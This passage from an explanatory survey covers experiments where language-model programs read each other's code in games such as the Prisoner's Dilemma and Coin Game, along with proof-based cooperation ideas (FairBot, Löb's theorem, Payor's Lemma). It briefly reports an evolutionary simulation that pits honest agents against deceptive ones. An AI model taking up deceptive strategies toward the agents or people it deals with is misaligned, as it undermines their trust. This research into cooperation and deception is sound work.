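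Programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat. When the researchers simulated evolution among plain payoff-maximisers, honest agents and deceptive agents, the payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma populations of either honest or deceptive agents were stable. Players met repeatedly and could respond to past behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether reading code alone would produce cooperation in a single game.

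Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write a best response to another program's code and improve it using the resulting payoffs and error messages. The two players took turns, each responding to the other's current program. The players quickly found the best outcome in three games where both get the same payoff, including one where each gets 11 for the best combination but −30 for some mismatches. In a harder task, collecting food together on a grid, performance was unstable and fell in later stages. The players had no conflict of interest, and because they took turns, neither had to predict a simultaneous choice.

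*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* goes further and drops code altogether. Players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them.

None of these experiments tests agents that act on formal proofs, so none tests Payor's Lemma. In the closest work, described by Levine, researchers formalised proof-based games in the proof assistant Lean and automated proofs that two given programs cooperate. Levine presents this work in connection with FairBot and Löb's theorem, not Payor's Lemma. Nobody appears to have published an implementation of a Payor-based agent. To build one, a programmer could have each agent try the bounded six-line argument before searching for anything else. Most of the remaining work would be proving, from each program's code, that the program follows the rule.
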